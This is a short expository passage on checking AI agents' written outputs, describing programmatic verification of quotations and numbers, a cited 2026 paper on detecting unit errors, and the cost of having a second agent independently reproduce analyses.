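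Programs can check fewer parts of prose, but they can check quotations and numbers. Chen and colleagues' software searches the sources for every quotation. It rejected about 6% of the agents' outputs in finance and 9% in law because a quotation wasn't in the sources word for word. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a program that extracts quantities from a summary and its source and flags differences in dimension or order of magnitude. It could catch a summary that changes grams to kilograms, but probably not one that attaches a correct figure to the wrong year.

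A second agent can check the conclusions by repeating the analysis from the same sources without seeing the first version. This takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues' system, which also finds the sources and writes the questions, used a median of 24.4 million tokens per finished task, about a third of them for building, reproducing and reviewing the analysis. For most prose, it makes sense to check every quotation and number with a program and to repeat only the analyses that an important decision depends on.
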